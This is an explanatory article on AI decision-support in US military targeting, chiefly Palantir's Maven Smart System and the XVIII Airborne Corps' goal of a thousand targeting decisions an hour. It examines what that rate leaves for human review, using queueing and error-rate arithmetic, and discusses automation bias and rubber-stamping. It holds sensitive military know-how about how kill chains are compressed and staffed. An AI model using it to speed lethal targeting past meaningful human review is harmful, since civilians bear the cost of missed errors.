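# Targeting rates and time per decision in AI-enabled kill chains

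## What is a kill chain, and where in it do people decide?

A kill chain is the sequence of steps an armed force takes to find a possible target, strike it and assess the result. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) defines it more briefly as "the process from initial detection to destruction". Since 2017 the United States has used artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up this work under a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. The programme's best-known product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, collects data from satellites, drones and other sensors, marks possible targets and helps staff pass them on for attack. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the system is now used by all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world.

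Some commanders have set goals for how many targeting decisions a small staff should make in an hour. A targeting decision is a choice to pursue, approve or dismiss a possible target, and many end without a strike. How long a person spends on each decision, and what they can check in that time, became a public dispute during Israel's war in Gaza and again in 2026, when the United States used Maven in its war with Iran.

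### One target, step by step

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the steps the soldiers practised: finding potential targets, identifying them, locating them, filtering them down to the lawful and valid ones, prioritising them, assigning them to firing units, and firing. Damage assessment comes afterwards. Suppose the target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher under some trees beside a farm.

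A drone films the farm. Computer-vision software, which classifies objects in images, marks a shape under the trees as a possible launcher. Before Maven, an analyst would have searched the footage frame by frame; now the analyst starts from the mark and decides whether it deserves attention. To help identify the object, the software labels it and can bring up radar data or intercepted signals from the same spot. The analyst judges whether the shape is a launcher or, say, a lorry carrying pipes. The label can be wrong. Soldiers told Probasco that one algorithm had performed worse when the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

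To locate the launcher, software quickly converts its position in the image into coordinates, but a precision weapon also needs an exact point of impact measured by a trained analyst. The staff then ask whether they may attack the launcher. Software can compare the coordinates with the no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals and schools that international law or the force's own rules protect. This comparison would not flag a clinic that opened last month and is missing from the list. Software can also estimate the harm that a given weapon would do to the farm. People have to judge whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the likely harm to civilians rules out the attack.

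Next, software ranks the launcher against other targets by criteria the commander has set, and proposes weapons that could reach it. Staff officers accept or change the ranking and choose the weapon. An officer with the necessary authority approves the strike, the software sends the order to the firing unit, and a crew fires. When new images arrive, an analyst decides whether the launcher is out of action or needs a second strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven software reviewing damage reports and producing a new target list within minutes, so that one round runs into the next.

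AI can therefore be used at almost every step. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, lists AI-enabled tasks from tracking objects to estimating collateral damage, and notes that the level of automation differs between them.

### What the Maven Smart System shows its user

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how Maven's user selects and strikes a target from a map. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each one appears inside a yellow box. The user can check the label and select the object. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After choosing one, the user can order the strike and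 watch its effects in the same program. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also let the user ask the system questions in ordinary English.

Much of the gain comes from having everything in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled in an interview that 97 per cent of the time used to go on gathering data and 3 per cent on analysing it. No published measurement supports those figures, but they explain why the designers tackled data handling first.

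In the XVIII Airborne Corps, as Probasco describes it, intelligence analysts review the images, decision-makers choose the targets, the chain of command approves the request and the firing units carry it out. A demonstration by one user makes this process, from yellow box to strike order, look like a few clicks.

### Nomination, validation and approval

When officials say a human decides, they may mean any of three acts. Nomination means proposing an object or person as a target. Validation means checking that the target is what its nominators believe it is and that the force may lawfully attack it. Approval is the authorised decision to strike.

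Under US targeting doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a target is nominated twice. An organisation first nominates an entity for study, and analysts open an electronic folder of evidence on it. A board or similar body later validates it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may use force. Subordinate commands then nominate the validated target again, this time for attack in a particular period, and the joint force commander approves a prioritised list. A "nominated" target may therefore be one that nobody has yet examined, or one that has been validated and awaits only the commander's approval.

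Before validation, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target, meaning to give a second opinion on what it is. The 2018 doctrine reserves vetting for targets that have a high risk of misidentification or may have both civilian and military uses, on the grounds that vetting every target would overstretch the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases.

The three acts can involve very different amounts of thought. An analyst who glances at a yellow box and passes it on has made a human decision, as has a board that spends an hour on one folder, or a commander who signs a list of two hundred targets that other people examined. The meaning of "validation" also varies. CSIS uses it for a person's check on the labels that AI puts on images, which is a narrower task than validation in the doctrine. An analyst can correctly confirm that a box contains a warehouse without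 settling whether anyone may bomb it.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How much of this happens under time pressure depends on when the force learns of the target. In deliberate targeting, staff prepare targets in advance and schedule a strike, or keep a plan ready until the target appears. An air base that analysts have studied for years would be a deliberate target. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff find, or whose status changes, during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. The launcher beside the farm is an example.

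For dynamic targets, the US military uses a six-step kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means establishing the target's identity and exact position. The fourth step, "target", includes validation and approval, as well as the choice of weapon and the estimate of collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of care in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but let staff describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike, as long as they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.

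Planned targets also go through the six steps, but for them the steps mostly confirm decisions that people made earlier. The length of the final review alone therefore doesn't show how much study a target received. A thirty-second check may follow weeks of study, or it may rely on a folder that nobody has opened for years.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it, commanders say*, retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement. A landmine is a crude precursor, and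 a retired officer in the same article noted that it cannot tell friend from foe. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished in the article between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling the kill chain".

The line is harder to maintain in practice, because a person can formally make the decision while contributing almost nothing to it. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without an examination that could lead to refusal. A reviewer may rubber-stamp because of automation bias, or simply because the queue is long. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that automation bias could reduce the approval of targets to "a mere formality". Some of the experts in Tech Brew's *The automated war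 machine goes into hyperdrive* thought that human oversight in the Iran war was already heading in that direction.

### Three measures of speed

People describe fast targeting with three different quantities. Throughput is the number of targeting decisions or strikes a force completes in a given time. Kill-chain time runs from detecting a target to striking it, including all the waiting and data handling in between. Time per decision is how long a person spends examining one target before approving or dismissing it.

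The three can change independently. Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite imagery now receive it in minutes, with targets already marked, according to Defense One. In the launcher example, faster imagery would shorten the staff's wait for a satellite image to confirm what the radar had detected, but the officer could still spend four minutes examining the evidence. The figures in this example are invented.

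| Stage | With older systems | With faster data handling |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a satellite image | 150 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Gathering other data and passing on the request | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Officer examines the target | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Firing unit prepares and fires | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Kill-chain time | 220 minutes | 20 minutes |

Kill-chain time has fallen from 220 minutes to 20, but the officer still takes four minutes per decision, so the maximum throughput is fifteen targets an hour in both columns. To raise it, the force must add officers or shorten the time per decision. Conversely, a large cut in time per decision can barely change kill-chain time. If the officer on the older systems had taken one minute instead of four, kill-chain time would have dropped only from 220 minutes to 217, too little for anyone watching that figure to notice.

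A very short kill chain does, however, limit the time for human review. According to Pigman, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has spoken of compressing a kill chain from hours to seconds. If a force detects, reviews and strikes a new target that quickly, the person reviewing it has seconds at most.

### The wish for speed before AI

Armed forces wanted shorter kill chains long before they had AI. In the 1991 Gulf War, American pilots tried to destroy Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers and largely failed, because the Iraqi crews could fire and drive away before an aircraft found them. In the 1999 Kosovo war, more than a dozen countries had a vote on what to bomb, and approving a fixed target took 14 days on average.

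General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, responded in about 2000 by setting a goal for strikes on fleeting targets. "I would challenge us to do it in single-digit minutes," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, also traces the six-step kill chain to Jumper and the late 1990s. Accounts of his goal differ slightly on its end point. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) counted the time until a shooter locked on to the target, whereas the 2003 article referred to striking it.

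In Afghanistan, a controller on the ground saw Taliban tanks and troops on a ridge and sent their coordinates to the command centre. A B-52 bomber hit them 19 minutes after the process began. Conditions were good because the target was in plain view, the controller was close enough to identify it, and he already had authority to release strikes on tanks in that area. Most targets were less clear, and ambiguous data slowed the decision.

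The Air Force tried to save time mainly by speeding up communication. Major General Daniel Leaf compared two training flights he had joined. British Harrier pilots, guided by voice from one landmark to the next, needed about ten minutes just to find their target. F-16 pilots who received the position over a data link saw and attacked theirs in less than a minute. Leaf thought that sending administrative data directly between machines would free people for more important work. He also noted that an aircraft 20 minutes away cannot complete a nine-minute kill chain, however fast the data link. That was one reason Jumper wanted missiles on the Predator drones that were already watching the targets.

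Jumper's goal was to limit how long the kill chain took for one fleeting target. The XVIII Airborne Corps later adopted a throughput goal of a thousand targeting decisions in an hour.

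## What did the XVIII Airborne Corps mean by a thousand decisions an hour?

The goal became widely known through Probasco's August 2024 study of how the corps developed Maven. She wrote that Army leaders hoped the system would help them meet a new vision for firing units, which was to make "one thousand high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in one hour. She described these decisions as "choosing and dismissing targets". If software marks a thousand objects and the staff dismiss 990, they have made a thousand decisions and chosen ten targets.

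The number predates her study. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, Chief Warrant Officer Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, described a series of exercises named "1,000 Decisions an hour", the most recent of which had taken place in June 2023. Neither writer explains why the corps chose a thousand or describes it as a quota that a unit in combat must fill.

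### How decisions became strikes

On 21 August 2024, Defense News covered Probasco's study in *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets per hour* (2024). Its summary line described the goal as enabling a team of 20 or fewer to "identify and strike" that many. By the next day, a listing of the story used "probe" instead of "hit", as does the Army Times version, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*. The body of the article described the goal as helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour" and never mentioned a thousand strikes.

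The two verbs imply very different strike rates. American forces struck about a thousand targets on the first day of the Iran war, so "hitting" a thousand an hour would be 24 times that rate.

The summary line also combined two numbers that Probasco had kept separate. She wrote that a targeting cell of 20 people had matched a much larger one from 2003. The thousand decisions an hour are a hope for the future, and she did not say how many people would make them. The two numbers are easy to combine because they appear in consecutive sentences in her study, but the claim that 20 people should make a thousand decisions an hour comes from the press coverage.

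### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. General Michael Kurilla, then the corps' commander, had told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". In the first exercise, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open at the corps' base in North Carolina. They passed its position to a Marine missile unit, which struck the tank.

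Passing that target took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. By August 2024 the corps could do it in under a minute, its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said at a conference (MeriTalk, 2024). Of the three measures of speed, this comes closest to kill-chain time. It shows how quickly information about one target reaches a weapon, but not how many targets the staff could handle at once or how long anyone looked at the tank.

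After an exercise in October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI for artillery, said that the time from identifying a target to settling on a response had fallen from as long as five hours to one hour, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He said that accuracy had improved too. He was describing a whole staff process, which is one reason his figure doesn't contradict Cogbill's figure of a minute.

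The corps repeated Scarlet Dragon about every 90 days. Between exercises, companies revised their software based on what the soldiers had found. Cogbill called the early rounds "a pickup game", held without formal Army approval and open to whichever units wanted to take part.

Some of the delays the corps tried to cut had little to do with finding targets. In early 2023 the corps and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a joint version of the Scarlet Dragon exercise called Scarlet Dragon Oasis. According to Defense One's *CENTCOM Exercise Aims To Speed Up the Pace of War* (2023), approval for the most sensitive targets could take days or weeks if it had to come from the Joint Staff, the defence secretary or the president. Staff printed documents in secure rooms and sent PowerPoint slides to Washington, backed by a hundred or more top-secret photographs.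 The organisers wanted everyone from the analyst to the defence secretary to see the same live data, so that a senior official could see, for example, that civilians had walked up to a communications site after analysts first identified it. The AI tools used for this work handled chores such as copying text and checking that an email had reached the right people.

Chabrier-Montijo reported that the staff reviewed a sensitive target within two hours during Oasis. They also sent targets from North Carolina to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and had a B-52 drop live bombs on the North Carolina range. In DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023), the corps' next commander, Christopher Donahue, said the force lacked a single display combining logistics, operations and intelligence data so that a commander could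 decide.

### What the June 2023 exercise tested

Chabrier-Montijo said the "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise was meant to "assure data readiness", meaning to check that the corps' data was fit to use. It tested Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting, a part of Maven that searches satellite images for objects such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The organisers injected thousands of detections within a given area to stress the analysts. The Army Research Laboratory and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, collected the results to improve the algorithms and plan what to photograph next.

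He gave no rate for the analysts, and he did not report how many of the detections were false or how many false ones the analysts let through.

His account offers a clue to what the corps may have been counting. Analysts using this software accept or reject each detection, and their answers help developers find the model's weak points. Vetting and validation come afterwards, against three documents the commander has already approved: a list of the most valuable kinds of target, a set of standards for information about a target, and a table of guidance on how to attack each kind. Accepting a detection and validating a target are both ways of "choosing" one, but accepting a detection may need only a look at an image.

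The goal could be fairly modest or extraordinary. Making a thousand judgments an hour about whether a shape in a picture is a launcher would be hard for a room of analysts, but not absurd. A thousand full validations an hour, with the law and the danger to civilians considered each time, would be far beyond anything in the corps' published accounts. Probasco uses the phrase "high-quality" but doesn't define a test of quality, so it's unclear from the phrase which one the Army had in mind.

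The corps also did not say whose decisions it would count. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, watched the people developing the system in 2023 and 2024. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that their diagram of the decision cycle had people at six points. Computers were replacing them at three, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike. If the thousand includes choices that software now makes, a force could move towards the goal without any person deciding faster.

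### Twenty people against two thousand

In her study, Probasco also wrote that the corps had used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". The corps' cell had roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The study came out of an agreement between Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the corps. The researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, watched an exercise, and received data from Maven. They were outsiders with unusually good access, which gives the claim more weight than a company's advertisement. But the corps supplied the data and had an interest in the result, and Probasco cites no source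 for either half of the comparison. She doesn't define "performance" or say how many targets each cell handled or over what period. She withheld some of this detail because Maven was in operational use and she thought its details unsuitable for publication.

Later writers have repeated the claim without adding evidence. CSIS called it the most striking public measure of Maven's gains and quoted Probasco's words. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the achievement to 2022, whereas CSIS placed it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. It credits an analysis by the Applied Physics Laboratory and CSET, but its references lead back to the 2024 study. It also strengthens the claim from a match in performance to 20 people doing "targeting work that had required 2,000".

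The US Air Force's statistical summary *Operation Iraqi Freedom: By the Numbers* (2003) lists 156 time-sensitive targets and 686 other dynamic targets in about a month. That is 842 targets in roughly 720 hours, or slightly more than one an hour. This average is a poor measure of all the Iraq cell's work, because the staff must also have examined many targets that they dropped, and the work came in bursts. Still, if the corps matched the cell's output in targets, its rate was hundreds of times lower than a thousand an hour. If it matched the cell's speed on each target, the result is about kill-chain time, not the throughput that the thousand-decision goal describes.

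The staffing figures are also hard to compare. "Benefitted from" could mean that 2,000 people sat in the cell or that the cell drew on a headquarters of that size. The corps's figure of 20 presumably doesn't include the programmers who retrained the algorithms. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and Probasco's team saw their engineers working beside the soldiers during exercises. The 2003 cell mostly redirected aircraft, while the corps developed its process for artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves describe planning air attacks as "significantly more complex" than Army targeting.

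The comparison makes it plausible that far fewer people can gather and pass on data with Maven, which fits Cukor's and Stanley's accounts of how staff used to spend their time. It is weak evidence about the quality of decisions, because Probasco gives no accuracy figure for either cell. A small staff could match a large one in speed while misidentifying more targets, or fewer. An exercise on a training range also can't show how many civilians the same process would have harmed in Baghdad.

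### Thirty targets an hour, or eighty

In Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg Businessweek, February 2024), one targeting officer estimated that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Nobody has published a timed trial to test his estimate. At 80 targets an hour each, 13 officers could sign off on a thousand targets in an hour if they did nothing else.

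The same officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson later told GZERO Media (2026) that the officer had been sceptical at first and could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. His pace had risen to about 2.7 times what it was before. Some of that increase surely came from time saved on fetching data, and some may have come from checking less, but an hourly total can't show how much each contributed.

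Bloomberg's reporting also produced the best-known figures on Maven's accuracy. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects in tests, while analysts working with the corps identified 84 per cent. Much of Maven's training data came from deserts, and the system did worse elsewhere.

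These scores are for software and people working separately. An analyst checking the software's answers might do better than either, by catching its mistakes and noticing objects that a tired person would miss. The analyst might also trust a wrong label and do worse than one working alone. The summary also omits false alarms, which could matter more than missed objects when the next step is a strike. If analysts identified a thousand objects at the 84 per cent rate, they would get 160 wrong. Later checks should remove many of those errors, but each check takes time.

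The figures are nearly three years old, so they are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy in 2026. They were already better than the results of the project's first trials in Somalia, where more than half of the detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. CSIS writes that performance has since improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no number. The programme hired the company MORSE to test its algorithms continuously, so newer scores almost certainly exist, but the Pentagon has not published them.

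### Five thousand targets a day

The largest figures come from Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*. An unnamed NGA official told her that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that large language models had added a further fivefold gain. In her interview with GZERO Media, she put Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the language models and 5,000 with them.

The two versions are consistent if the starting point was about 100 targets a day. Neither comes with a description of a test, and "process" could mean anything from adding an object to a list to preparing it for a commander's approval. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, that the language models speed up the procedures that lead to a decision but don't find targets in images. A fivefold gain in paperwork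 would be valuable to a busy staff, but it wouldn't make analysts five times faster at identifying a launcher in an image.

The only published count from a real war comes from Ukraine. After Russia invaded in 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian forces and passed their positions to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a name that avoided the word "target". Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its record day. Unlike the other figures, these count packages that the corps actually sent. They exclude detections that staff reviewed and dismissed, so the number of decisions must have been higher.

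Put on an hourly basis, the public figures look like this:

| Figure | Unit | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq campaign, 2003 | Time-sensitive and other dynamic targets | 1.2 |
| Corps' record day of support for Ukraine | Points of interest passed on | 11 |
| One officer without Maven | Targets signed off | 30 |
| One officer with Maven | Targets signed off | 80 |
| Maven before language models | Targets processed | 42 |
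| Maven with language models | Targets processed | 208 |
| The corps' goal | Targets chosen or dismissed | 1,000 |

The units differ too much to rank the figures, and a daily average doesn't show the rate in the busiest hour. Even so, a capacity of 5,000 targets a day averages about 208 an hour over 24 hours, roughly a fifth of a thousand.

### What other forces have measured

Britain and the US Air Force have also published speed claims, but neither measured decisions per hour. The British Army's Project Asgard links sensors, AI software and weapons in one network. The army took it to an exercise in Estonia in May 2025, and the Ministry of Defence announced that Asgard had cut kill-chain time, the time for finding and striking a target, from hours to minutes. The project supports a broader goal that General Roly Walker, the head of the army, set in 2024, which was to double the army's fighting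 power in three years and triple it by the end of the decade. Fighting power has no agreed unit, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the army had succeeded.

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments come closer to testing decisions. In 2025 the service gave the same simulated battle problems to people and to software and compared the responses they proposed. In the second experiment, the software answered within about ten seconds and produced about 30 times as many options as people working alone. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force cautioned that not all of those options were workable. After the third experiment, the Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best software's options were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those from people, who took about 19 minutes.

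DASH measured how quickly someone can propose a plan. A commander who receives ten good plans in ten seconds still has to choose one, and the published results don't include the time that takes. But the Air Force also scored the plans for quality, and it gave people and machines the same problems. The corps has published nothing similar for its thousand decisions.

### Has anyone reached a thousand?

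No public evidence shows that the corps, or any other force, has made a thousand targeting decisions in an hour. Chabrier-Montijo described an exercise with that name but reported no score, and a year later Probasco still described the goal as a hope. A demonstration would be convincing only if its organizers stated what counted as a decision, how many people took part, and how many of their choices were right. Manson told Hendrix that, to judge whether faster decisions mean less vetting in real operations, the public would need the military to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to confirm each target.

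The corps has also turned Scarlet Dragon to other problems. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes soldiers sharing data through Maven while testing defences against drones in December 2025. The round that began on 30 March 2026 dealt with commercial data and with supplying a force for more than 14 days of combat, according to *Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (Breaking Defense, 2026). Logistics reports were reaching the corps 18 to 24 hours late and were sometimes wrong. The officers who ran the exercise could not discuss its details because it is classified.

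## How much time does a given rate leave for each decision?

The average time available for a decision depends on the rate and on how many people are deciding at once:

seconds per decision = 3,600 × number of people deciding in parallel ÷ decisions per hour

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so a single approver making a thousand decisions an hour has 3.6 seconds for each one. If twenty people split those decisions and each decides alone, they have 72 seconds per decision. If every target needs two of the twenty, the team has to fit two thousand examinations into the hour, and each person has 36 seconds per target.

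### The 3.6-second figure

Critics of the corps' goal often convert it into seconds. Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, restates it as one decision every 3.6 seconds. *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on Maven and the Iran war, gives the same figure and adds that each of twenty "targeteers" would face a decision every 72 seconds. The arithmetic is right, but 3.6 seconds is the time between decisions across the whole team, and it is a person's time per decision only if one person makes all thousand. The 72-second figure, like the press coverage, combines the goal with the corps' twenty-person cell.

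Both figures are also averages, and the corps' goal counts dismissals as well as choices. In an hour, twenty people have 72,000 seconds of working time between them, an average of 72 seconds for each of the thousand detections. If 900 of those detections are obvious false alarms that take ten seconds each to dismiss, the dismissals take 9,000 seconds and leave 630 seconds, or more than ten minutes, for each of the other hundred.

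Dividing the work into stages also changes the time available for each decision. If sixteen analysts sort the thousand detections, they have 58 seconds for each. If they pass 50 to four officers for validation, the officers have almost five minutes per target. A commander who then approves all 50 alone has 72 seconds for each.

The relation also gives the number of reviewers a force would need for a given review time. At a thousand targets an hour, reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 167 people working without pause. If they spend a quarter of each hour on breaks, radio calls and handovers, the number rises to 223, and covering a full day in three shifts takes nearly 670. Twenty people working without pause could give ten minutes each to 120 targets an hour.

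Manson told GZERO Media that Maven's capacity was 1,000 targets a day and later 5,000. Those rates leave far more time for each decision than the hourly goal would. The table assumes that staff work round the clock and that a person examines every target.

| Rate | One person | Twenty people, each deciding alone | Twenty people, two per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
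| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 36 seconds |

### When targets arrive faster than people can check them

A team can work at its chosen pace only while it keeps up with incoming items. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on human review of AI output in fields such as patent examination, expresses this limit as an inequality: the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time.

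Twenty reviewers who each spend 60 seconds on a target can handle 1,200 an hour, enough to keep up with 1,000 new targets an hour. At 75 seconds they handle 960, and the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After ten hours, 400 targets are in the queue, and a new one waits 25 minutes for review.

Long waits begin before the team is overloaded, because targets arrive unevenly and a busy team has little slack in which to catch up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled people checking AI output with a standard formula from queueing theory:

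average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average time to complete an item

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team as a single fast worker. On that assumption, twenty people taking 60 seconds each complete an item every three seconds. If a thousand targets an hour arrive at random and c² is 1, the average wait is 15 seconds. The wait rises to about two minutes when reviews take 70 seconds and to more than four minutes at 71 seconds, and from 72 seconds it grows without limit. A few very long cases lengthen the wait for every target behind them. If c² were 3 instead of 1, each of these average waits would double.

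This variability can cancel out the benefit of working faster. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but 15 per cent of the tasks come back later with mistakes that take a long time to fix. The queue gets longer unless the team was already close to overload. In targeting, some mistakes never come back as work, because the force has already destroyed the building. A targeting cell's queue could therefore look manageable while errors that never return to it accumulate.

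### Ways to clear the backlog

The team that takes 75 seconds per target is 3,000 seconds of labour short each hour. A 21st reviewer would cover the shortfall by raising capacity to 1,008 targets an hour, but that person has to be trained, hold the right security clearance and be available. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, even doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. If a fivefold rise in processing produced five times as many nominations, a cell of twenty would need a hundred people to keep the same time per target.

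The force could instead reduce the number of nominations, for example by raising the confidence score a detection needs before the software shows it. Naito favours limits on inflow, which should be easier to impose here than in a patent office, where anyone may file an application. A commander can cap the software's output. However, analysts would then never see some real launchers.

Delay costs little when the target is a bunker that will be there tomorrow. A mobile launcher may have gone.

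Triage means examining some nominations properly and dropping others. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, analysed an operator who must decide what a series of surveillance camera feeds show. Following models from psychology, they assumed that the chance of a correct answer follows an S-curve as viewing time increases, staying low for a while, then climbing steeply and levelling off. An operator with too many feeds for the time available does best to skip some and divide the time equally among the rest. When waiting also carries a penalty, the best time per feed shrinks as the penalty rises, until it reaches a minimum. Beyond that point the operator does best to drop the feed, because a shorter look would achieve too little to justify delaying the others.

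Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 100 nominations, ten of which are wrong, and catches 10 per cent of the wrong ones when spending 36 seconds on each nomination, but 80 per cent when spending 72. Reviewing all 100 would mean catching one wrong target and approving nine. If the reviewer instead picked 50 at random, spent 72 seconds on each and dropped the rest, about five of the 50 would be wrong and only one would get through. About 45 correct targets would be dropped and not struck. This reduction in errors depends on not attacking the dropped targets. If they went forward by default, about six wrong targets would get through instead of one.

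Srivastava and colleagues also show that equal time for every item is best if people learn most in the first moments and steadily less afterwards. The operator in their model is rewarded for correct answers but not penalized for wrong ones, so the model is a poor guide to how cautious a targeting cell should be.

The last option is to shorten the reviews. At 72 seconds per review, the team in the example can just keep up with arrivals, and at 60 it has time to spare. Review length is the only thing left to change when the staff is fixed, the software sets the number of nominations, and the commander will accept neither delays nor dropped targets. Reviewers can shorten their reviews without asking anyone, and the throughput figures improve when they do.

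Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer could reasonably respond this way without being lazy or biased towards the machine. Every minute spent on one item delays all the items behind it. Their reviewer glances at an item, estimates the chance that it is wrong and checks it only if that chance exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of a minute's delay to the queue ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

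The top line rises with congestion, so a busier reviewer lets more items through unchecked and spends less time on those they do check. In one worked example, a larger share of risky items adds to the congestion and raises the threshold from 11 per cent to 33 per cent, so the reviewer would now pass an item with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The threshold would stay low if missed errors did very great harm, and in targeting they can kill many people. But that harm affects the reviewer's choice only to the extent that the reviewer takes it into account.

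Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides some evidence that people do behave like this. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and approved more applications, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Examiners have hours rather than seconds for each decision, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to targeting.

### How many wrong approvals get through

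The number of errors that pass a review depends on three quantities:

wrong approvals per hour = nominations per hour × share wrong × (1 − catch rate)

In an invented example, reviewers receive 1,000 nominations an hour, 10 per cent of them wrong, and catch half of the wrong ones. If they approve everything else, they approve 950 targets an hour, of which 50, or about 5 per cent, are wrong. Their records would show the 50 bad nominations they rejected, which looks like evidence of careful work, but not the 50 errors they missed. Naito makes the same point about institutions in general, which learn from the errors they detect.

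More accurate software reduces wrong approvals only if the number of nominations doesn't grow faster than the error rate falls. Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, so 50 wrong nominations are approved. If the error rate halves to 5 per cent but the number of nominations triples to 3,000, the same catch rate lets 75 through. The catch rate would probably fall too, because each reviewer would have a third of the time for each decision. If a team catches 70 per cent of errors at 500 nominations an hour but only 50 per cent at 1,000, with 10 per cent wrong in both cases, doubling the rate raises wrong approvals from 15 an hour to 50.

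A second reviewer who also catches half the errors would cut the original 50 to 25, as long as the two people miss different things. But if both rely on the same outdated record, the second may catch nothing. *Kill Chain* describes how this happened before NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The military's database did not show that the embassy had moved, and each review of the target relied on the one before. Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer who studied the case, wrote that the growing pile of documents "created the illusion of multiple validations".

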